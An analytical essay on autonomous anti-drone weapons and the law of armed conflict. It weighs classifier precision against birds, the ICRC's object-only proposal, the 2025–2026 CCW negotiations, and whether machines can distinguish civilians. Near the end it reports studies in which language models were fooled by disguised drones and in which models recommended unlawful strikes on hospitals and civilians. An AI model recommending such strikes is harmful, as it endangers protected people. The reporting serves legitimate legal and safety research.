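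Confirming the individual target can easily go wrong with small flying objects. If the camera turns towards a radar track and finds a drone, the soldiers need to be sure that the drone is the object being tracked and not another object in the same picture. The check must also remain valid until the weapon takes effect. Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they have lost sight of him. By the same logic, when a radar track breaks and the software opens a new one nearby, the old track's label shouldn't carry over automatically.

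Sari insists that the duty concerns the particular object in the soldiers' sights. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that does not establish that the vehicle on a sensor's screen is a launcher and not a lorry. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a commander at the siege of Sarajevo. It refused to let the character of a whole zone decide whether attacks within it were lawful. If an army announces that it will treat every drone over a district as hostile, civilians may keep their drones away, which would make any drone there more likely to be military. But a farmer's drone that strays into the district does not become a military objective because of the announcement.

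### Features that define a target and features that stand in for it

How much a machine can help verify a target depends on what its sensors measure. Sari compares two Israeli weapons that can identify targets by themselves.

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, its operators load a library of hostile air-defence radar signals. The Harpy flies to the area, searches for transmissions and compares each one with the library. If it finds a match, it dives onto the transmitter, but it breaks off the attack if the radar switches off before impact.

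The operators have decided in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The Harpy then searches for the signals that define this category, since an active air-defence radar emits them by definition. Sari argues that a match therefore directly applies the operators' legal judgement and leaves little for the machine to decide. An enemy could cause a false match by building a decoy that copies the signal, but attacking a decoy wastes a munition and doesn't by itself harm anyone the law protects.

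The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera and a neural network. In normal use, the pilot selects the type of target and assigns a specific target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more independent version, sent to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It would have to classify every vehicle it saw, rank those that qualified as targets, choose one and track it until impact.

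Such a weapon identifies a vehicle as a military objective indirectly, from features that its network has learned to associate with one, such as the shape of a hull or a barrel. These features are proxies, and the weapon is only as reliable as the link between them and the legal category. In an example from the ICRC, soldiers drive converted utility trucks, and a weapon that looks for trucks of that shape may well strike the similar trucks of fleeing civilians. Sari adds that if the weapon kept adjusting its target descriptions or its required level of certainty by itself, it would start to become unclear whether it was applying a legal judgement or making one.

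A bird-drone classifier that controlled a gun would be closer to the second weapon, because it would use flashes in the radar echo as a proxy for a drone, and "drone" as a proxy for "military objective". Physics links the flashes to rotors, at least at short range, but how reliably "drone" indicates a military objective depends on who else is flying in the area.

The nearest equivalent to the Harpy in drone defence would be a receiver that recognised the control signal of a purely military drone. But it would miss drones that transmit nothing, and it would do little to help identify the owner of a shop-bought quadcopter.

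### Whether a machine may carry out part of the check

The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a machine may perform any of the legal part of verification. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. An autonomous weapon strikes without further human intervention, so people must decide this before they activate it. They must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

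Sari objects that nobody can verify a specific target before there is one. Operators who launch a Harpy may not know which radar it will find, or whether it will find any. If only people may verify targets, and they must verify each particular object, no weapon that chooses its own targets could be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should drop the claim that legal assessments can never be left to a machine. Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but it doesn't specify what tools they may use to do so.

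The ICRC could reply that operators can restrict a weapon so tightly that they have in effect judged every possible target beforehand. If a gun guards an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, and its crew knows that only enemy missiles could match its target profile, they have very little left to verify after activating it. This reply works in surroundings that simple, but it is much weaker for a gun aimed at small drones over land, because the crew can't know which birds and hobbyists' drones will appear in the next ten minutes.

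Sari argues that if people can feasibly check a target, and would do so with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires commanders to involve them, other things being equal. The exception is when the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the protection gained from the extra check. By that reasoning, soldiers with 71 seconds to spare against a slow drone should look at the camera picture, but soldiers with less than a second to spare against a fast one may not have to.

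### A duty to try, not a duty to succeed

Attackers can hit the wrong object without breaking Article 57. When states negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, one draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that this implied an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the states settled on requiring attackers to do everything "feasible". Sari explains that this means everything practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The military considerations include competing demands on scarce reconnaissance equipment and the danger to troops who would have to collect more information.

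Suppose the soldiers at the depot check the radar track, the camera picture and the list of friendly flights, and everything points to an enemy drone. They shoot it down, and it turns out to be a journalist's. They made a mistake, but they probably did not break the duty to verify. Now suppose they fire as soon as the radar classifies the object as a drone, without looking at the camera picture already on the screen, and by luck it is an enemy drone. They probably broke the duty even though the target was lawful.

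An army's equipment therefore affects what it must do. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. A unit is expected to use a thermal camera at night if it has one, but is not in breach if it has only binoculars.

The duty also continues until the attack begins. Sari cites the British manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere. With drones, the relevant information can change in seconds, for instance when a colleague reports over the radio that the drone belongs to an ambulance service.

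### How certain attackers must be

The treaty sets no percentage, and the standards that Sari collects from national manuals and an ICRC commentary differ considerably. The table compares these standards with the two precision figures calculated earlier for Ahmad and colleagues' experimental classifier, which were 64% when a test drone flew in every recording and 1.2% when one drone appeared per day. The comparison is for soldiers who know only that the classifier has reported a drone.

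| Source | Standard | At 64% precision | At 1.2% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary, 1987 | Even slight doubt calls for more information | Not met | Not met |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Not met | Not met |
| United Kingdom | No attack if there is substantial doubt | Probably not met | Not met |
| Norway | More likely than not a lawful target | Met only if at least 78% of the drones are military objectives | Not met |
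| United States | Honest and genuine belief in good faith, not mere speculation | Doubtful | Not met |

Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, so the other entries are judgements. Most people would consider a 36% chance of being wrong substantial doubt, though a British court might disagree. The American standard is the hardest to compare with a percentage, because it depends on what the commander actually believes. But a commander who knew that about 82 of every 83 declarations were false could hardly believe in good faith that the next one was right.

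The 78% in Norway's row is the share of drones that are lawful targets. With that share, the chance that an object declared a drone is a lawful target is 0.64 × 0.78, or about 50%. In the trials that chance was zero, because all the test drones belonged to the experiment. A gun that fired on every object the classifier declared a drone would have fired only on civilian drones, birds, cars and pedestrians.

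Many lawyers reject the strictest standard as unrealistic, because information in war is rarely complete. Expert manuals set no threshold. Under one of them, the test is whether a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would have had enough doubt to hold fire. Sari and the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss think the certainty required depends on the military advantage of the attack and the risk that a mistaken identification would create, so looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake.

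A fixed threshold and a sliding one can lead to opposite answers. Suppose a patrol boat far out at sea detects an object that has a 30% chance of being an armed drone heading for the boat and a 70% chance of being a gull. A threshold of "more likely than not" would forbid the shot. A sliding standard could well allow it, because the crew's lives are in danger and a mistake would kill one bird. Now suppose an object over a town has a 64% chance of being an enemy reconnaissance drone, but may otherwise be an ultralight with a person on board. Norway's threshold alone would not rule out the shot, but a sliding standard almost certainly would.

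The sliding standard makes more sense for drone defence, where a mistaken shot can hit anything from a gull to an airliner. But it also makes it easier for a frightened crew to persuade itself that the danger justifies a doubtful shot, and harder for an investigator to prove otherwise. An army could reduce this problem by using the standard to write fixed rules for each place, such as a ban on firing over the town without a clear camera picture.

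### Confidence scores and legal doubt

Sari suggests that a weapon can apply the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt by holding its fire whenever its confidence is below a set level, provided a reasonable commander would accept that level. Some lawyers object that words such as "doubt" refer to a human state of mind, and that a country may therefore reserve such decisions for people. Sari replies that the presumption prescribes what to do when information falls short, but not who or what has to apply it.

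Even if Sari is right about the law, a commander could still misapply it, because a high confidence score can mean a low probability that an object is a drone where drones are rare. A commander who sets the firing threshold at 0.9, thinking this means 90% certainty, has not set a level that a reasonable commander would accept. To set an acceptable level, the commander would need to know how common drones are in the area and what share of them are hostile.

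Both of these facts can change overnight. If the enemy stops flying drones for a week while the gulls keep coming, the same score means a much lower probability that the target is a drone. Because the duty to verify continues until the attack, the commander would have to update the threshold, which may become inadequate within days.

### The same classifier in two places

The table below uses the classifier that produced both precision figures. The classifier declares 98% of drones at least once and raises 3.4 false alarms an hour. Only the number of hostile drones changes, except in the last column, which also adds one civilian drone for every two hostile ones.

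| Hostile drones | Declared objects that are hostile drones, if no civilian drones are flying | The same, with one civilian drone for every two hostile ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 an hour | 22% | 20% |
| About 6 an hour, the rate of test flights in the trials | 64% | 49% |
| 20 an hour | 85% | 60% |
| 66 an hour | 95% | 64% |

The figure in the last column cannot exceed 67%, however many drones arrive and however good the classifier is, because a third of the drones are civilian. Keeping civilian drones on the ground would raise that limit.

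Suppose an army uses this classifier at a trench on the front line and at a town 100 km behind it. Civilians have left the area around the trench, hostile drones arrive 66 times an hour, and many fly too fast for the soldiers to take a second look. A declaration there is right about 95% of the time, and further checks may not be feasible. Firing on the radar's label could satisfy Article 57, at least under the less strict national standards.

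In the town, one hostile drone appears per day, and nearly all of the classifier's declarations are false. A camera is available, and there is usually time to check. Firing on the label alone would fail every standard in the earlier table and skip a feasible check. The commander can still lawfully use the classifier to point the camera, because turning a camera is not an attack.

If the town's commander instead connected the classifier to an automatic gun, Article 51 would also apply. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. A gun expected to fire at about 82 other objects for each hostile drone would be hard to defend against the same charge. If wild birds are civilian objects, even the shots at gulls would technically count against the commander.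 A more serious objection would be that the radar also tracked cars and pedestrians in the trials.

Precision weights all these errors equally. At the trench, 5% of the declarations are false, or about three or four an hour. Few lawyers would object if these were all gulls, but 95% precision may be unacceptable if one of them each day is an ambulance on a ridge. An army that wanted to rely on the figure would have to find out what the false alarms were.

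The 95% figure is also an average over many objects, while the duty to verify applies to each one. A soldier may know things about a particular object that the average leaves out. If it has been circling above a rubbish tip for ten minutes with plainly identifiable gulls, the chance that it is a hostile drone is far below 95%. The chance is above 95% if it has just dropped something that exploded.

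Even when attackers are certain about the target, they must compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. Soldiers who are 99% sure that a drone is the enemy's may still have to let it go if it is only taking photographs and their bullets would come down on a crowded market. Sari points out that attackers can make this comparison only once they know which object they are going to attack and what is near it. An autonomous weapon could pass the decision back to a person, which takes time; make it by itself, which few experts think current software can do; or hold its fire whenever civilians might be at risk, which would often leave it idle near a town.

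## Whether weapons can be confined to machines and spare living beings

Much of the difficulty in verifying targets would disappear if autonomous weapons never attacked people. John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed in 2006 that machines should target other machines, while people should decide whether to attack people. An armed robot would destroy the enemy's weapons, like shooting at an archer's bow instead of the archer. Soldiers usually have their weapons with them, so Canning also wanted the robots to carry non-lethal devices to persuade the enemy to abandon the weapons first.

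The ICRC now wants a related rule in a treaty. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that it wants to keep armies from using the autonomous weapons it finds least acceptable, not to outlaw every such weapon. In its position paper, it proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

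The main reason for the ban is that an autonomous weapon works from a target profile that people choose in advance, but a soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. Armies also don't agree on how to signal surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter.

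The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police forces might use such weapons against people and armed groups and criminals might acquire them. Both concerns would remain even if a machine could tell soldiers from civilians perfectly.

The reasons for the limit on objects are more like the problem of telling birds from drones. A tank remains a military objective for longer than a truck borrowed for military use, and usually looks less like anything civilian. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that recognises an enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger.

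### The argument from signatures

The case for attacking only objects can be set out in three steps:

1. Machines have signatures that living beings lack, such as the flashes of a rotor or the transmissions of a radar.
2. Engineers can build a weapon that fires only when its sensors find such a signature.
3. Therefore, the weapon will spare living beings.

Research on birds and drones tests the claim about signatures and, to some extent, whether sensors can find those signatures reliably. It can't establish that living beings would be safe, because the researchers only classified echoes, pictures and sounds, and didn't fire at anything.

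The claim about signatures holds up well at close range, because rotor blades move much faster than wings. One of Rahman and Robertson's networks classified none of its bird pictures as drones, but the test was too small to rule out an error rate of almost 1%.

At long range, a drone's rotor signal becomes too faint to detect while its body is still detectable. A weapon that fires only on a rotor signal will then hold its fire, so it will miss drones but spare birds. One that falls back on speed and flight path relies on features that birds share. The network that Atkinson and colleagues tested had to label every picture, and it mistook about one bird picture in ten for a drone. The evidence therefore favours a strict rotor rule over classifiers that try to recognise drones without a detectable rotor signal.

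However, a strict rule leaves less time to shoot. If a low-power radar detects the blades at no more than 220 metres, the defenders have at most 4.4 seconds to shoot a drone flying at 50 metres per second. A more powerful radar that detected the blades at 1.6 to 2.1 km would give them 32 to 42 seconds, so the strict rule is more practical for an army that can afford such a radar.

The claim about signatures is weaker in clutter. A flock may resemble a large drone. A gull near a drone may also share its echo, and the weapon could then fire at the gull because of the drone's rotor. A fan on a hospital roof has a rotor too, so a gun that followed the rule literally could fire at the hospital. Requiring the target to move would exclude the fan but not the gull.

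The enemy can also choose drones without the rotor signature, such as those with flapping wings, and a gun that fires only when it detects rotors would not fire at them. If the defenders added flapping wings to the target profile, they would put birds at risk again.

### Two ways to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold for firing makes a weapon less likely to miss drones but more likely to hit living beings, because it then fires in more of the cases where the evidence is doubtful.

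As an invented example, suppose a classifier's scores for birds and drones follow two bell curves of equal width. At one threshold it recognises 90% of drones and mistakes 10% of birds for drones. Other thresholds then give these results:

| Aim | Drones recognised | Birds mistaken for drones |
|---|---|---|
| Miss one drone in 100 | 99% | 41% |
| Make both errors equally often | 90% | 10% |
| Mistake one bird in 100 | 59% | 1% |
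| Mistake one bird in 1,000 | 30% | 0.1% |

A gun with the first setting would fire at two birds in five, while one with the last would let seven drones in ten through. A better classifier reduces this trade-off. One that could recognise 99% of drones while mistaking 1% of birds for drones could be set to spare 99.9% of birds and still recognise 94% of drones.

The two aims also require different tests. Engineers who want to avoid missing drones can choose a threshold by flying test drones and counting how many the system recognises. To protect living beings, they also have to count errors on living beings separately from other false alarms. Suppose one system raises 20 false alarms a day, all from empty balloons and roof fans, and another raises five, all from gulls. The second has the lower false alarm rate but would shoot more animals. In the trials that Ahmad and colleagues describe,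 the researchers did not count errors on birds separately, so they couldn't have made this comparison.

No threshold on a "drone" score protects somebody standing next to a drone, because a real drone should score highly whoever is beside it.

### People inside and beside machines

A rotor detector can spare a gull because the gull is a separate object without a rotor. A person beside a drone has no rotor either, but that doesn't protect them if the weapon fires at the drone. When a surveyor catches a quadcopter by hand, a perfect detector will find a rotor at arm's length from the surveyor's face. At one kilometre, a one-degree error in the radar's direction shifts the aim by about 17 metres, so a gun relying on that radar alone could hit the surveyor even if it was aiming at the drone. To avoid this, the weapon would need another sensor that could find people, and a rule for holding fire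 when it did.

Some people also fly with a propeller. A paramotor pilot hangs under a fabric wing with an engine and propeller strapped to his back, and ultralights, like the one a fighter nearly fired on in Lithuania, normally have propellers. A profile that required both a rotor and a very small aircraft would exclude most of these aircraft. Since a small quadcopter can't carry anyone, it is one of the best cases for the object-only proposal.

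The targets on the ICRC's list are harder cases because many of them have crews. A tank usually holds three or four people, an M113 troop carrier up to 13, and a large destroyer about 300. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. A weapon that recognised a tank's hull and killed the four soldiers inside would comply, because the rule limits what can trigger the weapon and doesn't require it to spare people. The ICRC can defend this, because the law already lets soldiers attack an enemy tank and its crew.

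Some of the people inside may be legally protected from attack. Armies also use the M113 as an ambulance, so a target profile based on the shape of the hull could match a vehicle full of wounded soldiers. An ordinary troop carrier may be transporting prisoners. Users who don't know which vehicle the weapon will strike can't check beforehand who is inside.

Anti-vehicle mines are a simple, old example of weapons meant for objects. Many need more than 100 kg of pressure to explode, so a person can usually walk over one without setting it off. But they kill people in buses and tractors, and a large cow may be heavy enough to trigger one. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines does not ban mines designed for vehicles. The ICRC's wording on autonomous weapons closely follows the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

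Canning's original version is hard to apply to small arms. A robot would need extraordinary aim to destroy a rifle without injuring the soldier holding it. It could destroy the rifle fairly safely if the soldier put it down, but persuading the soldier to do so would be the difficult part.

Neither version offers animals much protection. Because the ICRC's ban refers only to persons, a gun that shot gulls wouldn't violate it. The limit to objects that are military objectives by nature would exclude gulls as intended targets, but the gun could still mistake one for a drone.

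### Keeping people out of reach

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a weapon doesn't have to recognise people if nobody can get near its targets. According to the ICRC, armies mostly use autonomous weapons this way already. The weapons' usual targets are missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and in almost all cases an operator watches and can intervene.

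Limits on time can help a great deal. Suppose a civilian strays into the danger area once every ten days on average, at random. The chance of at least one civilian entering depends on how long the weapon is active:

| Time active | Chance that a civilian enters |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.07% |
| 1 day | 10% |
| 30 days | 95% |

Switching a weapon on for only ten minutes protects civilians better than many classifiers could, and it works even if the weapon can't recognise people. The limit is only practical if defenders know roughly when an attack is coming.

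Limits on place are harder to apply to drone defence, because anti-drone guns mostly protect places with people in them, such as towns and trenches. One option is to let the gun fire only well above the horizon. If it can't fire below an angle of 10 degrees, its lowest line of fire over flat ground is 88 metres up at a distance of 500 metres, far above anyone standing there. But the gun couldn't fire at a drone flying 80 metres up until it was about 450 metres away, or at one 30 metres up until it was 170 metres away. If the defenders had to stop drones at least 500 metres out, as in the earlier example, both would already be too close. Bullets that missed would also still fall to the ground, where they could hit people.

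Barriers and warnings don't keep birds out. Defenders could switch a gun to manual control during migration, but the enemy could choose that time to attack.

Limits on target type protect people better than they protect birds. If the target profile covers only small uncrewed aircraft, the gun shouldn't fire at a bus or a person on the ground, even if it occasionally mistakes a gull for a drone. This is a strong reply to the objection about crews, although it doesn't protect the surveyor beside the drone.

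The limits also have to last. The ICRC reports growing military interest in more types of target and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Mines show the risk of weak limits, because armies used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and a mine without a self-destruct mechanism can remain dangerous long after the fighting has moved on.

### What states have agreed so far

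States have discussed such limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised during the talks.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, came fairly close to an object-only rule. One of its measures was to limit weapons to a defined area and "restrict their use to military objects", though the text did not explicitly ban targeting people. Another would limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. Both were things that states "should" do, which made them weaker than the text's prohibitions, and the group had agreed on the wording only provisionally. "Military objects"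 is also vaguer than "military objectives by nature", although the ICRC interprets the provision to mean the latter.

The limit on objects did not last. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised rolling text dated 5 June 2026 and a draft final report circulated on 7 July. By the July draft, the limit had gone, and there was still no ban on targeting people, as the ICRC pointed out in its August working paper:

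| Text | Weapons that target people | Limit on which objects they may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025 | No explicit ban | "Military objects" |
| Draft report, July 2026 | No ban | No limit to military objectives by nature |
| ICRC's proposed additions, August 2026 | Banned | Military objectives by nature |

The ICRC nevertheless urged states to keep the July draft as a basis for negotiations. It valued the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and its requirement for testing in realistic and varied conditions. For an anti-drone gun, those conditions ought to include birds.

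The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

States disagree about whether they need new law. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia, the United States and others argue that existing law is enough. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that its work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that the text's references to human judgement and control set no new legal standards. By contrast, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric first called in 2023 for new rules by 2026. In a joint appeal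 on 25 August, they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol.

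In November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In August, it had reported that 130 countries had expressed support for one (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The November figure is the better guide to what was possible at the conference, but under the consensus rule even a large majority could not force a decision.

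The conference instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC can at least propose its ban on targeting people and its limit on objects again under the new mandate, but any of the 128 parties can block either.

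## Whether success with birds carries over to people

Unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, armies that want them will have to show that software can recognise the people the law protects. People may be tempted to use the results with birds and drones as evidence, and could draw opposite conclusions from them. A pessimist would argue that nobody should trust a machine to tell civilians from combatants if it still mistakes gulls for drones. An optimist would argue that classifiers have improved steadily with birds and will do the same with people.

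Many errors with birds come from a weak signal, and a person can be much easier to observe. Through the 3-degree lens described earlier, a drone 35 cm wide covers 51 pixels at 500 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall covers about 250 pixels from head to foot, and a one-metre rifle held sideways covers about 150. Software that confuses a distant gull with a drone may therefore find the rifle easily.

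Optimists overestimate what better software would achieve, because the law often protects people for reasons that don't show in a picture. Higher-resolution images and better neural networks help a machine work out what something is, but they don't supply that missing information.

### What changes when the target is a person

A drone's rotors have to turn fast to keep it in the air, so the link between rotor flashes and drones holds in any country or war. No such link exists between a person's body and civilian status, which depends on conduct, role and context. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a partial defence of autonomous weapons, notes that civilians can lose their protection by acting as lookouts, calling in mortar strikes on a mobile phone or carrying supplies to fighters. A man phoning his mother from a rooftop looks just like one directing mortars,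 even through a sharper camera.

A person's status can also change while a weapon is tracking them. A bird remains a bird, so software can safely average its scores over several seconds to smooth out mistakes. Suppose a weapon averages a soldier's scores over five seconds. His score for "fighting" is 0.95 until he drops his rifle and raises his hands, when it falls to 0.05. The average then takes 2.5 seconds to fall to a firing threshold of 0.5, and a munition flying at 50 metres per second covers 125 metres in that time. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would cut the delay to about 0.3 seconds, but the weapon would then not fire on more of the soldiers who are still fighting.

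Injury is harder to recognise than surrender because it may involve no gesture. A wounded person and a soldier waiting in ambush may both be lying still beside a rifle, and *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), a proposal for markings that machines can detect, points out that an autonomous weapon would have to tell them apart.

Labelled examples are scarcer too. Researchers can put a GPS logger on a drone and a tag on a bird, but no instrument records whether somebody is a civilian. Lawyers would have to judge the footage, and they wouldn't always agree. If two of them agreed on 90% of the clips, a classifier that matched one of them perfectly would score only 90% against the other. Actors can stage surrenders, but it is much harder for them to imitate somebody in shock from blood loss.

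People also adapt to the classifier in a way that birds don't. If word spreads that a weapon won't fire on anyone with raised hands, civilians will raise their hands, and some fighters may do so to get closer. If engineers respond by having the classifier give raised hands less weight, they would endanger everyone who surrenders honestly.

Finally, mistaking a civilian for a target can kill that person. Mistaking one bird in a hundred for a drone would be a good result for most of the classifiers described earlier. At a crossroads that 500 civilians pass each day, a classifier with the same error rate would mark five of them as targets.

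### Observation, recognition and judgement

In a 2020 article on autonomous weapons and the principle of distinction, the legal scholar Elliot Winter divided the task into observation, recognition and judgement. The table applies this division to birds and people.

| Part | Bird or drone | Civilian or combatant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Collecting an echo, picture or sound | The same, often at shorter range |
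| Recognition | Matching it to rotors or wings | Matching it to a uniform, a rifle, a red cross or raised hands |
| Judgement | Not needed for the label | Deciding whether the law protects the person at that moment |

Winter saw judgement as the main difficulty. Wood counts him among the critics who doubt that machines can pick up the subtle cues that separate civilians from fighters, but also cites him as claiming that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. These views are consistent, because a weapon could recognise every uniform and still not work out that the man wearing one has stopped fighting.

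Success with birds is evidence of how well machines can observe and recognize things, and optimists have a fair case on those abilities. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows ordinary image-recognition software finding the protective markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It ranks such problems from easy to difficult, with people incapacitated by wounds as a possible later addition. But one example doesn't establish an error rate.

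Newer models can recognise objects without special training. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) simulated teams of drones defending an area, with language models deciding which objects to pursue. The models received a picture of each object but no training for the task. Over five episodes, the team using a near-frontier model lost no defenders in collisions with birds or civilian drones, while each team using a cheaper model lost three to five.

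The researchers then disguised the intruders, using pictures of real drones built from stuffed birds, with mechanical parts still visible. The stronger model dropped these intruders from pursuit in 59 to 61% of its decisions, compared with 1 to 16% before the disguise. A one-sentence warning in its instructions lowered the figure to between 0 and 25%.

The pictures were reference images, not views from a moving camera, and the simulation paused while the models answered. Civilian drones also had their own picture, so a model could tell them from intruders by appearance, which would not work if a surveyor and an army flew the same quadcopter.

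Evidence about judgement comes from tests in which language models make military decisions in written scenarios. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models accounts of 136 engagements, based on real conflicts since 1945 with the names removed. They measured how often each model's recommendations complied with the law and how many of the applicable legal limits the model mentioned.

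| Models | Recommendations that complied | Legal limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading closed models | 85 to 92% | 83 to 90% |
| Three large open models | 76 to 82% | 70 to 78% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31 to 39% | 25 to 30% |

Models that mentioned more of the limits also complied more often, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations occurred because the models failed to identify a rule, not because they rejected it. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

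A compliance rate of 92% is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't predict how the model would behave in the field. The model reads written descriptions of what is there, so it doesn't have to recognise a hospital in a blurred picture. The scenarios also centre on legal dilemmas such as human shields, which makes them harder than much of ordinary soldiering. Military lawyers wrote the scoring checklists, but three of the nine models, including the one that came first, applied them.

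An earlier test had worse results. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7%, and on average they accepted more civilian harm late in a crisis than early. LLaMA chose 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The two studies measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast models are improving, but in both, the results differed greatly between models.

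### Whether the weapon or the commander has to distinguish

Wood thinks the critics hold weapons to a standard that the law applies to people. A rifle or a bomb can't tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody considers it unlawful for that reason. The principle of distinction governs attacks, so commanders have to know a weapon's failings and avoid using it where they would matter. If an anti-tank weapon sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks, commanders may have to keep it away from building sites.

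Wood also objects to how broadly the critics define autonomous weapons. Their definition would cover both a humanoid robot soldier and a naval gun that shoots down missiles. The general claim that such weapons can't distinguish military from civilian targets is false of the naval gun, because incoming missiles have no civilian counterpart. This is a good reply to the general claim, but it does little to show that weapons aimed at people can tell soldiers from civilians, since the clearest examples all attack objects.

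For people, Wood relies on the wording of Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". A weapon therefore has to recognise acts such as laying down a rifle and raising both hands, not the intention behind them. Wood reports that some existing platforms can do this, but he gives no error rates, and a gesture that is clear at 20 metres in daylight may be unclear at 300 metres in smoke.

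Article 41 also protects those who "should be recognized" as unable to fight because of wounds. Wood argues that who should be recognized depends on what the attacker can be expected to know. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded enemy screaming, but a pilot flying past at speed can't, so the law requires less of the pilot. By the same reasoning, the law would require more of a weapon that hovers nearby with a good camera.

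In civil wars, where fighters often wear no uniform, Wood would have soldiers and weapons hold their fire on a person until that person takes part in the fighting. Like the strict rotor rule for drones, this rule lets doubtful cases go. The lookout with the phone would usually escape, which is a military disadvantage, but the rule respects the presumption that a person is a civilian when in doubt. It is less safe where civilians carry guns to protect themselves, because a shopkeeper aiming at a looter may look like a fighter.

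Wood argues from an invented example. An enemy command centre stands in a city, usually with five to ten civilians inside, and the attack is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker must not use the bomb if the drone is available.

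This drone is a very poor classifier, since it misclassifies about half the civilians as soldiers. But as Wood points out, it would still kill fewer people than the bomb. Critics can answer that the bomb's victims die because they are near a target, whereas the drone selects each janitor it shoots. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre, and that a drone executes a process and doesn't make attacks of its own.

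That reply is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is not civilian. If the drone selects people one by one, they seem to be targets too, not only the building. The comparison also leaves out other weapons. If a human pilot steering the same drone by video could recognise a mop, Wood's own reasoning would require the attacker to use one.

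### The case against deep learning

Commanders can follow Wood's advice only if they know what their weapon does badly. The legal scholar Joshua Hughes argued in 2019 that deep learning makes this very hard to know. Networks have no grasp of context, people can rarely follow how they reach a decision, and a network may appear to work as intended when it doesn't. Hughes accepted a few very narrow uses as lawful, but concluded that fully autonomous weapons should not rely on deep learning for target recognition unless the networks can understand context and explain their decisions.

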